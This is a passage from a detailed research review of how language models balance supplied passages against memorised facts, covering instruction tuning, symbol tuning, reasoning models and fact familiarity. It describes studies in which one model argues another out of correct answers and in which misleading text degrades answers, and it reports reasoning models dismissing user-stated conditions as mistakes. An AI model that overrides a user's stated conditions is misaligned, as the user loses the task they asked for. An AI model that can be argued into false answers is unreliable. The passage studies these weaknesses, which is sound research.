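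s = average over response tokens of [ largest share of attention that any head gives to the user's text ]

using the heads in one middle layer of a small tuned model. They treated a response as context-dependent if s was above 0.6. By this measure, only 10% of the responses in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, were context-dependent. The figure was 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. The proportion depends on the threshold, but it suggests that context-critical examples may be a minority in real data, contrary to the assumption in Goyal and colleagues' proof.

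Wang and colleagues kept the other examples and added a special token, called a *context-dependency indicator*, to the instructions that did depend on the context. They wanted the model to associate the indicator with close attention to the user's text, so that a user could add it to a prompt when the text mattered. They tuned three base models on each of the three datasets. The table shows Llama-2-7B's results with ordinary tuning and with the indicator. MT-Bench measures general instruction following, which GPT-4 rates on a scale up to 10.

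| Tuning data | Recall of the planted sentence | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% to 70.1% | 76.8% to 79.1% | 6.49 to 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% to 97.3% | 83.8% to 85.8% | 5.71 to 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% to 92.5% | 82.9% to 83.1% | 5.78 to 6.23 |

SQuAD scores rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Recall of the planted sentence rose in six, stayed perfect in two and fell in one. These gains support the method, but Wang and colleagues' claim that it doesn't compromise general ability is too strong, since the MT-Bench score fell in three combinations. They acknowledge that the indicator may also pick up unrelated features of the marked examples, such as their style, especially when few examples qualify. They did not test whether the indicator makes models follow passages that contradict their memory.

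### Symbol tuning

Flipped-label tests of Flan-PaLM showed that instruction tuning can also weaken a model's use of examples in a prompt. Flan-PaLM's training prompts usually contained both an instruction and meaningful labels, so the model could ignore the examples and still do the task.

Symbol tuning removes this shortcut. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets. They deleted the instructions and, as in the earlier "foo" and "bar" tests, replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, here numbers, words or strings of letters from a set of about 30,000.

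They then tested the models on six other tasks with flipped labels, which had never appeared in symbol tuning. This time they scored answers against the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed the prompt more often. Average scores rose by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model. The symbol-tuned models did about as well as PaLM before any instruction tuning, or better.

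That restored an ability that was modest to begin with. Average accuracy was still not significantly above chance, although the models clearly followed the flipped labels on some tasks. On ordinary prompts with both instructions and meaningful labels, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly.

At each size tested, models followed flipped labels better when Wei and colleagues mixed more symbol-tuning data with the ordinary instruction data. The models' reliance on memory after instruction tuning therefore depended on the training examples, as Goyal and colleagues argue it does when models are given passages. These results don't establish whether symbol tuning would also make a model accept a false passage.

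### How far the results apply to current systems

Goyal and colleagues' models all had about 7 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested none above 27 billion, so it isn't clear how the rise and fall would change in a much larger model. A model that knows more can answer more of the examples in the same dataset from memory. If Goyal and colleagues' explanation is right, a larger model tuned on the same data should therefore shift back towards memory sooner or further. That would fit the view that larger models rely more on memory, but their experiments don't test it.

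Tuning data has also changed in size and content. The largest collection in Wang and colleagues' experiments had about 208,000 conversations. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), supervised tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model used about 2.3 million reasoning traces and then another 2.2 million examples. The second set includes function calling, where a model requests information or an action from outside software. The model often couldn't know the software's results in advance, so these examples could strengthen its reliance on the prompt. But longer training also allows more time for examples that can be answered from memory to take effect, and the two changes could cancel out.

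The Instruct model then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning, whereas Goyal and colleagues' experiments stop after supervised tuning. A later stage could make the fall larger or reverse it. There is little evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) lists earlier studies of knowledge conflicts and reports that none of them compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

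The evidence from newer models is mixed. *Rewired or Gated?*, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* and *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) find, with some exceptions, that contradicting context influences tuned models less than their base versions. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) also cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues in which base models outperformed tuned ones in retrieval-augmented generation. These results are consistent with a shift towards memory, but they compare models only before and after tuning. Wangsajaya and colleagues followed a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, throughout supervised tuning, and any fall in its reliance on context was much smaller than the one in Llama2-7B.

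Goyal and colleagues show two failures in commercial models from 2024. In one, the prompt told o1-mini to rely on an article that supported the answer "Klimt", but the model answered "Kahlo". Single examples like this show that the problem can occur in a heavily tuned model, but not how often it occurs or whether tuning caused it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still repeated false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's tests, so if tuning shifted them towards memory, the shift was not enough to prevent this.

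## Whether reasoning before answering makes models resist or accept contradicting passages

A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to detect that a passage contradicts its memory, but researchers disagree about how this affects its answer. One view is that reasoning lets the model check the passage against its memory, so it should reject more false passages. Another is that reasoning lets a false premise spread further, because each step builds on the ones before it. A third is that the model already leans towards the passage or towards its memory once it has read the prompt, and its reasoning mostly follows that tendency.

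### Two kinds of comparison

Some experiments switch reasoning on and off in a single model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* that Qwen3's two modes share the same weights and differ only in the prompt template. The non-thinking template contains an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its answer. Comparing the modes shows what written reasoning does in a model that has already had reasoning training, but not what the training did, because both modes have had it.

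Other experiments compare a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same developer, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek started from V3's base model and trained it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. A difference between R1 and V3 could come from any part of this training, or from the reasoning that R1 writes before each answer.

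As with preference tuning, measuring the effect of reasoning training requires checkpoints of one model from just before and just after that stage, each tested with and without written reasoning. Even then, the result might not apply to other models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on how they were trained. They link hallucination to training only on another model's reasoning and to starting reinforcement learning without a round of supervised training first.

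### What reasoning does to memory alone

A model can check a passage only against facts that it can recall, and reasoning helps it recall more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models on single facts that require no chain of deductions, and found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. A model that reasons may therefore recall a fact that contradicts a false passage when it would not have recalled that fact by answering directly.

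But reasoning can also lose a fact. Wang, Zheng and colleagues asked five sizes of Qwen3 questions from TriviaQA, without any passage, in both modes:

| Qwen3 size | Wrong directly, right with reasoning | Right directly, wrong with reasoning | Share of correct direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 21.8% |
| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
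| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10.2% |

Reasoning helped overall at every model size, but when the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned first, it got about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning wrong. In those cases its reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, more reasoning adds no new evidence and can lead it to confuse one name with another. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary variation between attempts.

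Suppose an experimenter filters for known facts by selecting questions that Qwen3-8B answers correctly without reasoning, then adds a false passage and switches reasoning on. With reasoning on, the model would probably miss some of those questions even without the passage, and an experimenter who measures only accuracy would wrongly attribute those errors to the passage. A fair comparison should use questions that the model answers correctly in both modes.

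### Arguments from another model

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning helps a model resist false text. It tested whether language models could talk one another out of correct answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. One model was told to assume that a wrong option was true and to argue for it. The other model then saw the question with this argument, presented as the answer of a fellow participant in an experiment. The persuasion rate was the share of its initially correct answers that the second model changed to that wrong option.

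Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, can either reason or answer directly. When these models were the ones being persuaded, switching reasoning on lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points if they saw only the persuader's final argument, and by 10.4 points if they also saw the persuader's chain of thought. The second drop may be larger partly because showing the chain of thought raised the persuasion rate by about 21 points on average, which left more persuasion to prevent.

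Much of that rise had little to do with the quality of the argument. In a follow-up test on Qwen2.5-7B, which answers directly, the persuasion rate was 46.3% without the persuader's chain of thought and 65.8% with it. Replacing the chain with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3%, and replacing it with repetitions of the conclusion gave 70.9%. Such a model can evidently be persuaded by length and repetition alone. Reasoning might protect a model by making it consider what the text claims, but Zhao and colleagues did not run this follow-up on a model that was reasoning.

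Asking ordinary models to "think step by step" lowered their persuasion rates only slightly. The published prompt also told models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so ordinary models may have had little room to write out steps.

Reasoning did not always keep the model from accepting a false argument. One question asked which animals were the source of the influenza viruses behind most pandemics, and the persuader argued for "humans". The answering model first reasoned that such viruses often start in animals, but then accepted the persuader's claim that a pandemic only really begins once a virus has adapted to people, and answered "humans". The false premise spread through its reasoning, which changed the meaning of the question to fit the argument.

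Resisting another model's argument is a different task from resisting a passage. The persuasion prompt included the instruction to answer "based on your knowledge", so a model that answered from memory was also following instructions. The correct option was still visible, and the false claim came from a participant with no special authority. When a user supplies a document, by contrast, it may be reasonable for the model to answer from it. Lower persuasion rates therefore show that reasoning can help a model keep a correct answer when it is instructed to use its own knowledge, but not that the model would reject a passage presented as its source.

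Reasoning also helps modestly when a user's question contains a false assumption. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) compared models such as GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 at different levels of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2% to 11% on average, but it also led the models to give fewer neutral responses. When the models supported a claim, they tended to recall evidence for it while reasoning and build on that evidence. This would help when the claim is true, but it would make a false claim more convincing.

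### Choosing between documents

Reasoning also seems to help when retrieved documents disagree. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which was known to contain the answer, and placed that document in five different positions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned, its accuracy varied less with the document's position.

To see why, they picked out 65 questions on which reasoning gave more correct answers across the five positions. They attributed 38.4% of these cases to the model's failure to compare or reconcile conflicting documents when it answered directly. They attributed another 27.7% to reasoning helping the model identify the relevant document, and could not explain the remaining 33.9%.

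The 38.4% amounts to about 25 questions, all chosen because reasoning had done better on them. It isn't the share of document conflicts that reasoning resolves, and the selection leaves out any conflicts on which reasoning did worse. The researchers drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset and didn't plant contradictions, so any disagreement arose by chance.

Because one document holds the right answer, a model can find that answer by comparing the documents with one another and with the question, even if it has no memory of the fact. When the only document is a false passage, the model can compare it only with its memory.

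### Misleading background information

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to misleading text. The study used 6,828 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, which covers school subjects from biology to figures of speech. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading snippets of background information, each around 35 tokens long. One question asks whether the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant any more because it is too crowded is a paradox or an apostrophe, and a misleading snippet defines a paradox as an exaggeration for effect.

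They tested Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B with reasoning on and off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Added text | Qwen3, direct | Qwen3, reasoning | Hunyuan, direct | Hunyuan, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35 | 96.22 | 70.09 | 83.06 |
| First misleading snippet | 76.20 | 79.87 | 69.70 | 71.15 |
| Second misleading snippet | 74.34 | 77.30 | 63.50 | 68.61 |
| Both misleading snippets | 74.87 | 77.03 | 63.59 | 62.48 |
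| One helpful, one misleading | 85.76 | 93.01 | 74.40 | 83.26 |
| One irrelevant, one misleading | 78.94 | 84.31 | 69.93 | 72.22 |

With no added text, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points in Qwen3 and 13.0 in Hunyuan. With both misleading snippets, it raised Qwen3's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered Hunyuan's by 1.1. Adding both snippets lowered accuracy by 19.2 points in Qwen3 and 20.6 in Hunyuan when the models reasoned, and by 11.5 and 6.5 points when they answered directly. (The paper's discussion gives 18.92 points for Qwen3's fall when reasoning, but that is the fall with the second snippet alone.)

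*Thinking in a Crowd* concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage from misinformation. Misleading text did reduce accuracy more with reasoning on, but Qwen3 still answered more questions correctly with reasoning than without it in every row of the table. A Qwen3 user who knows that some of the supplied text is misleading would therefore still do slightly better with reasoning on. In Hunyuan, reasoning would make little difference when both snippets were misleading.

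The larger falls may also reflect which questions the models could answer without added text. In that condition, Qwen3 answered 10.9% of the questions correctly only when it reasoned, and Hunyuan 20.5%. Answers that depend on reasoning are probably easier to overturn than answers the model can give directly. If the misleading snippets overturned all the answers that depended on reasoning, that would explain more than half of Qwen3's fall and nearly all of Hunyuan's. The rest of Qwen3's fall would be about 8 points, less than it lost when answering directly. *Thinking in a Crowd* doesn't show which questions the models lost, so reasoning may have weakened answers they already knew, or it may only have failed to add the correct answers it usually adds.

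The models wrote longer responses when they reasoned about misleading snippets than about helpful or irrelevant ones. This suggests that they detected a difficulty but often failed to resolve it. Yao, Liu and colleagues describe a related pattern in fact-seeking questions, which they call flaw repetition, where a model makes several attempts that all rest on the same mistake. That could explain how a false definition persists through a long chain of thought. However, *Thinking in a Crowd* analysed reasoning errors only on questions with no added text, so it provides no direct evidence of a false snippet spreading through the reasoning.

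Adding one helpful snippet to a misleading one restored much of the benefit of reasoning, which then raised scores by 7.3 points in Qwen3 and 8.9 in Hunyuan. This fits the results for DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning helps most when the prompt contains a correct alternative, and less when the model must recall it from memory.

### DeepSeek-R1 on false passages

Marjanović and colleagues ran a test much closer to the standard experiment. They used three passages for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions: the original, correct passage and two written by GPT-4o mini, one factually incorrect and one irrelevant and distracting. For correct and incorrect passages, they counted a response as following the text if it contained the passage's answer. For distracting passages, they counted how often the model declined to answer.

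| Passage | V3 | R1 | Average length of R1's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: gave the passage's answer | 69% | 70% | 199 tokens |
| Incorrect: gave the passage's answer | 78% | 78% | 219 tokens |
| Distracting: declined to answer | 93% | 94% | 1,311 tokens |

The two models behaved almost identically, which counts against reasoning having a strong protective or harmful effect. But with only 100 questions, a real difference of several points could easily have been missed. Marjanović and colleagues did not filter for facts the models already knew, so some of the 78% involved no conflict with memory. They might also have counted responses that gave the false answer and then corrected it. The correct passages were a different kind of text, and their answers may have been harder to extract, so the higher rate for incorrect passages doesn't mean the models were more likely to follow a passage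 because it was false.

In one case, a passage stated that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1's reasoning included the fact that Oslo lies at about 60 degrees north, far south of the circle, and suggested that the passage might contain an error. R1 still settled on Oslo, on the grounds that the question was "based on the passage provided". It compared the correct fact with the passage, consistent with the checking view, but didn't reject the passage. Such reasoning may not show how a model actually made its choice.

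R1 deferred even more completely to examples with flipped labels. Marjanović and colleagues gave it 32 labelled film-review phrases and asked it to label another one:

| Share of examples with flipped labels | Correct by ordinary meaning | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

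With every label flipped, a model that followed the labels perfectly would have scored about 2%, so R1 followed them almost completely. Its reasoning was longest when three quarters of the labels were wrong and no simple rule fitted them all. In one such case, it inferred that the label depended on whether the phrase contained an even number of "e"s. R1 readily follows patterns in the prompt, but reasoning may not be the cause. Large models without reasoning training can do the same, and Marjanović and colleagues report no V3 scores for this test.

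### How long models reason about a passage

R1 wrote only about 20 more tokens for an incorrect passage than for a correct one, but over 1,000 more for a distracting one. The model can stop early when an incorrect passage supplies an answer, but continues reasoning when the passage is irrelevant. If checking a passage against memory takes many steps, R1 does surprisingly little checking when the passage appears to answer the question.

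*IRB* (2026) tested models on automatically generated factual questions and found the same tendency in all the reasoning models it examined, which wrote fewer reasoning tokens when they had retrieved text. Some questions rested on a false premise that the models should have pointed out. Even models that could detect the false premise from memory often tried to answer once they had retrieved text on the subject. They did better when the retrieved documents were obviously irrelevant, because they ignored these and relied on memory.

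Supplied text can shorten reasoning even when it has nothing to do with the task. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long input cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning on mathematics problems from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. When the model answered without reasoning, its responses shrank by only 19%. The same study found shorter reasoning at every Olmo 3 reasoning checkpoint it examined, so the effect isn't confined to one stage of training. Distracting passages lengthened R1's reasoning, perhaps because it searched them for an answer, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't depend on the surrounding text. These results suggest that a model may reason least about a supplied text when checking that text is most important.

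### Faithfulness in summaries

Summarization can also test whether reasoning keeps a model close to its source. As in the InstructGPT tests, the sources are unaltered, so the results mainly show whether a model adds or distorts information.

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, including meetings, medical consultations and everyday chats. They split each summary into single facts, had another model check each fact against the conversation, and measured faithfulness as the share of facts the conversation supported.

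Reasoning made the summaries more complete but not more faithful. R1 covered 71.7% of the key facts and V3 60.1%, but V3 was slightly more faithful, at 96.2% against 95.7% or 95.3% for R1 (Zhou and colleagues report both figures). The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness and its instruct version 95.3%, while the two versions of GLM-4.6 tied. Smaller Qwen3 models, which can switch reasoning on and off, also tended to be less faithful with it on. The losses are small but consistent in direction, both between separate models and within models that can switch reasoning on and off.

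In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) found that o1, o3 and GPT-5 wrote more faithful summaries on eight datasets than GPT-4.1 did with any of several prompted reasoning methods, such as planning a summary or revising a draft. This may not contradict the findings above, because the reasoning models differ from GPT-4.1 in many other ways and their advantage may not come from reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in faithfulness between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

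Yuan and Zhang also varied the amount of reasoning, which is a more direct test. Giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve its summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source. The two studies agree on this point. More reasoning may help a model decide what belongs in a summary, but it may also give the model more chances to infer things the source never stated.

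### Whether reasoning carries out an existing preference

Differences between the prompts could explain much of the disagreement. The persuasion prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, and reasoning helped models rely on that knowledge. R1 interpreted its task as answering from the passage, and it followed the passage despite recalling a contradicting fact. In both cases, reasoning supported what the prompt seemed to ask for, which fits the view that a model's preference for the passage or its memory comes before its reasoning.

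However, reasoning seems to do more than carry out a preference. If that were all it did, it should rarely change an answer, yet in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests it turned between 16% and 19% of Qwen3's answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. These may be the answers the model was least certain about, in which case a model would keep its answer when its preference was firm but could move either way when it was weak.

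Reasoning models can also favour memory over the prompt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often ignored the new conditions and followed the familiar solution. In one kind of failure, which Jang and colleagues call input distrust, the model treated the stated condition as a mistake. It checked the text against memory and rejected it, as the first view predicts, but here the text was right and the user wanted the model to follow it.

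A single experiment could separate the three views. It would use one model, counterfactual passages and only questions that the model answers correctly both with and without reasoning. The experimenter would vary whether the model reasons and whether the prompt tells it to use the passage or its own knowledge. The views predict different effects of reasoning on how often the model follows the passage:

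| View of reasoning | Told to use the passage | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| It checks the passage against memory | Less often | Less often |
| It spreads the false premise | More often | More often |
| It carries out an existing preference | About as often, or more | About as often, or less |

None of the studies above varies both reasoning and the instruction in this way. The persuasion study comes closest to the right-hand column, and its result fits both the checking view and the preference view. R1's result belongs nearer the middle column, but it comes from comparing two models, so it can't show how R1 would have answered without reasoning.

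## Whether the familiarity of the fact explains the effect of size

Models of different sizes have learned different facts, so comparing them raises the same problem as comparing reasoning with direct answers. A larger model that more often answers from memory instead of following a passage may give memory more weight in general, or it may just have learned more facts well enough that a passage doesn't change its answer. If this difference in learning fully explains the effect of size, a small model should answer from memory just as often as a large one on facts that both have learned equally well.

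### How the known-fact filter can reverse a trend

Suppose two models read 1,000 passages, each of which contradicts a different fact. The small model has learned 300 famous facts, and on 40% of them it answers from memory instead of following the passage. The large model behaves identically on those 300, but it has also learned 500 obscure facts, on which it answers from memory 10% of the time. Neither model can answer from memory about a fact it hasn't learned.

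| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous facts: resisted / known | 120 / 300 | 120 / 300 |
| Obscure facts: resisted / known | 0 / 0 | 50 / 500 |
| Resistance over all 1,000 facts | 12% | 17% |
| Resistance after the known-fact filter | 120 / 300 = 40% | 170 / 800 = 21% |

The two models treat every fact they both know in the same way. Without the filter, the large model seems more resistant because it knows 500 more facts and so has more chances to resist. With the filter, it seems about half as resistant as the small model because the obscure facts lower its average.

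Two studies of the same models could also report different trends with size if one filtered facts more strictly. Sun and colleagues required the same answer under every phrasing of a question, and they describe the facts that passed as a conservative lower bound on what a model believes. In the invented example, a filter strict enough to remove all 500 obscure facts would leave both models at 40%.

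Testing both models on the 300 shared facts removes this selection effect, but the large model may still know the shared facts better. Suppose now that either model resists 25% of the time when it is moderately confident of a fact and 70% of the time when it is highly confident, and that the large model is highly confident of more facts:

| Confidence in the fact | Facts | Small model resists | Large model resists |
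|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate in both models | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Moderate in the small model, high in the large | 100 | 25 | 70 |
| High in both models | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| All shared facts | 300 | 120 (40%) | 165 (55%) |

The large model resists the supplied text more often overall only because of the middle row. A fair test of size compares the models on the same facts at the same confidence, as in the top and third rows. A difference there would show that size has an effect beyond that of familiarity.

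Matching facts by confidence has its own weakness, because confidence measurements are noisy. The facts on which a small model appears as confident as a large one will include some where the small model's confidence was overestimated by chance. The small model would tend to follow the supplied text more often on those facts even if size had no effect. Measuring confidence several times, with different phrasings, would reduce the error.

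The same confidence score can also mean different things in different models. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that models gave to the first token of their answers. On facts with a single unchanging answer, the base Llama-2-7B had an average confidence of 0.36 and an accuracy score of 42.6 out of 100, while the chat version had 0.76 and 46.8. Tuning seems to have doubled the model's confidence while adding little to its knowledge, so a raw confidence score is a poor basis for matching a base model to a tuned one.

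### Popularity and the three regimes

Jeripity Venkata uses popularity to estimate familiarity and argues that earlier studies of conflict between supplied text and memory contradict one another because they mix three regimes. In Regime 1, the model sees only a document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. In Regime 2, the conversation also includes the model's own answer, and the outcome depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact. In Regime 3, an instruction specifies which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

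The experiments used 9,970 calls to five recent models. Jeripity Venkata divided 450 questions into three equal groups by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page each month. In Regime 2, he had the model answer a question, then told it that a new source disagreed, gave it the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model followed the sentence, first for the least-read third of subjects and then for the most-read third.

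| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% to 98.7% | 95.3% to 71.7% | 11.8% to 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% to 98.7% | 94.6% to 71.0% | 11.8% to 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% to 97.3% | 96.0% to 94.5% | 11.8% to 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% to 94.0% | 64.4% to 43.4% | 76.5% to 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% to 72.0% | 84.6% to 53.8% | 55.9% to 27.3% |

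When the models saw only the false sentence, four of them followed it almost every time, so familiarity could make little difference. Llama was the exception, but a minority of its refusals concerned absurd claims, such as that an Assyrian king was the father of the US senator Rand Paul, which a model can reject without knowing who his father was.

Popularity mattered much more once the model had committed to an answer. In separate regressions for each model, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%. If the logarithm is natural, one unit means about 2.7 times as many views. For a model that follows 80% of false sentences, a 31% reduction would lower the odds from 4 to 1 to 2.76 to 1, or a rate of about 73%. The 40% estimate, for Gemini, is the least certain because Gemini's rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points between the least-read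 and most-read groups.

The instruction had a larger effect than popularity. The rate was nearly 100% when the prompt named the document as the source, but fell to between 6% and 71% when it named the models' own knowledge. Popular subjects still made the models more resistant, although each figure in the last column of the table covers only 33 or 34 questions. These figures average lower than the overall rates, perhaps because only the overall rates leave out answers that matched neither source.

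Page views are an indirect measure of what a model knows. They measure the popularity of the subject, so a little-known fact about a famous person counts as familiar. Jeripity Venkata did not filter for known facts, and without the false sentence the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. So in many Regime 2 conversations, the model gave up an answer that was already wrong. When a single prompt included its earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time if that answer was wrong and 56.6% if it was right. Part of the effect of popularity may therefore come from whether the model knows a fact at all, rather than how firmly it holds the facts it knows.

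The study is a preprint by a single author, and its regressions for each model use popularity as the only predictor. Its discussion also misreports one result, giving GPT-5.5's rate for the least-read subjects as its rate for well-known facts. Even so, the pattern appears clearly in four models from different developers. This shows that familiarity affects how a given model behaves, but not whether it explains the effect of size, because the five models aren't different sizes from one family.

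### Facts that have changed

A model may also have often read several versions of the same fact, such as who a country's prime minister is. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared static facts with facts that had changed over time. They estimated how changeable a fact was by counting its edits on Wikidata, a public database. They gave three tuned 7-billion-parameter models Wikipedia passages in which they had replaced the answer with a similar one.

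Static facts were the easiest to override. After reading the passage, Llama-2 changed its answer to the false one in 78.4% of cases for static facts and 61.0% for facts that had changed. The number of edits also predicted resistance better than popularity did. Its correlation with how far a passage shifted Llama-2's answers was −0.27. The correlation for popularity was +0.10, although the familiarity explanation predicts a negative correlation. All the predictors together explained only 14% of the variation in whether Llama-2 changed its answer.

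This result is surprising, because a model that has learned several competing answers might be expected to change its answer more easily. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues suggest that competing answers make it harder for a passage to establish a new one. Without a passage, the false answer was indeed less probable for changeable facts than for static ones. But the model's uncertainty, measured by how much its answers varied before it read a passage, had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far the passage shifted them.

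Dey and colleagues reproduced this result, but they also reproduced the opposite result from MULAN, an earlier benchmark. MULAN tests a model only on facts it answers correctly and confidently. The base Llama-2 accepted a replacement for 72.0% of the changeable facts and 59.8% of the unchanging ones. The scoring method doesn't explain the disagreement, because changeable facts were still easier to override when Dey and colleagues applied DynamicQA's measures to MULAN's facts.

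The more likely cause is that the two benchmarks define changeable facts differently. MULAN goes by the type of fact, so a head of government counts as changeable and a place of birth does not. DynamicQA goes by edits, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changeable facts had an edit count of only two. Some of those edits may be corrections or alternative names, since the set includes questions whose answers don't change, such as who directed a film.

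Jeripity Venkata also tested the number of edits to the subject's entry alongside popularity, and found that only popularity predicted resistance. But edits to the whole entry are a poor measure of whether the particular fact had changed. Augenstein, a co-author of DynamicQA, still describes changeability as the more consistent predictor. The evidence so far supports only the narrower conclusion that popularity alone doesn't capture how a model learned a fact.

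### How models learn to rely on confidence

Popularity and edit counts are rough guides to what a model read in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data directly in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained small, eight-layer models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They then tested the models with altered biographies of these people, and checked whether the models could use a biography of someone new.

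When each training document described a person only once, the models memorized the facts but could not use new biographies supplied to them. When each document described the same people twice in different words, the models also learned to use supplied text, because the first description helped them predict the second. But these models followed the text when it contradicted their memory, even on facts they had memorized with high confidence.

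A small amount of error in the training documents changed that preference. Kim and colleagues altered details in the first descriptions with a probability of 1%, so copying from the first description to the second would be right about 99% of the time. Once a model's memory became more reliable than that, relying on memory lowered its training error, and it began to prefer memory when memory and text conflicted. But the models also gradually stopped using text even when they needed it, and by the end of training their accuracy on biographies of new people was only 31.5%.

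Making some people much more common than others prevented most of this loss. Kim and colleagues used a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common. With this distribution, accuracy on new people ended at 84.0%. When the text conflicted with memory, the models came to rely on memory for the most common 5% of people but kept following the text for the rarest 5%, including on some facts they could recall without it.

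When facts appeared with uneven frequency but the training text contained no errors, the models mostly followed the supplied text at every level of confidence. A model therefore learns to link confidence with resistance from data in which the surrounding text is sometimes wrong. Two models could be equally confident of a fact and still respond differently to the same passage because their training data differed in reliability.

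Later training can change the link too. Kim and colleagues found that a short second round of training on error-free biographies made a model rely less on memory. A model first trained without errors relied more on memory after a second round that included them, and the change was greater for facts in which it had higher confidence.

Instruction tuning also had a large effect on two real models. Tuning on the TULU dataset lowered Pythia-6.9B's share of memory answers from 86.8% to 18.3% and raised its share of context answers from 5.3% to 77.7%. Olmo-7B's share of memory answers fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Shifts this large probably come more from a change in how the models use their knowledge than from a loss of it. Goyal and colleagues saw only a small net rise in context-following when they tuned Llama2-7B on TULU, so the effect also depends on the model and the test.

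These experiments establish cause and effect, which studies of finished models cannot do, but they used tiny models and very uniform biographies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from real models is only correlational.

### Comparing sizes at similar familiarity

Size and familiarity do seem to work together. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compared real names, such as Adele, with names invented by GPT-4, such as Udo König. They tested six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of question. For each question q, they calculated a susceptibility score:

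χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) )

A is the model's answer, c is a context and p(c) is its probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the context shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. A score of 0 means no context has any effect.

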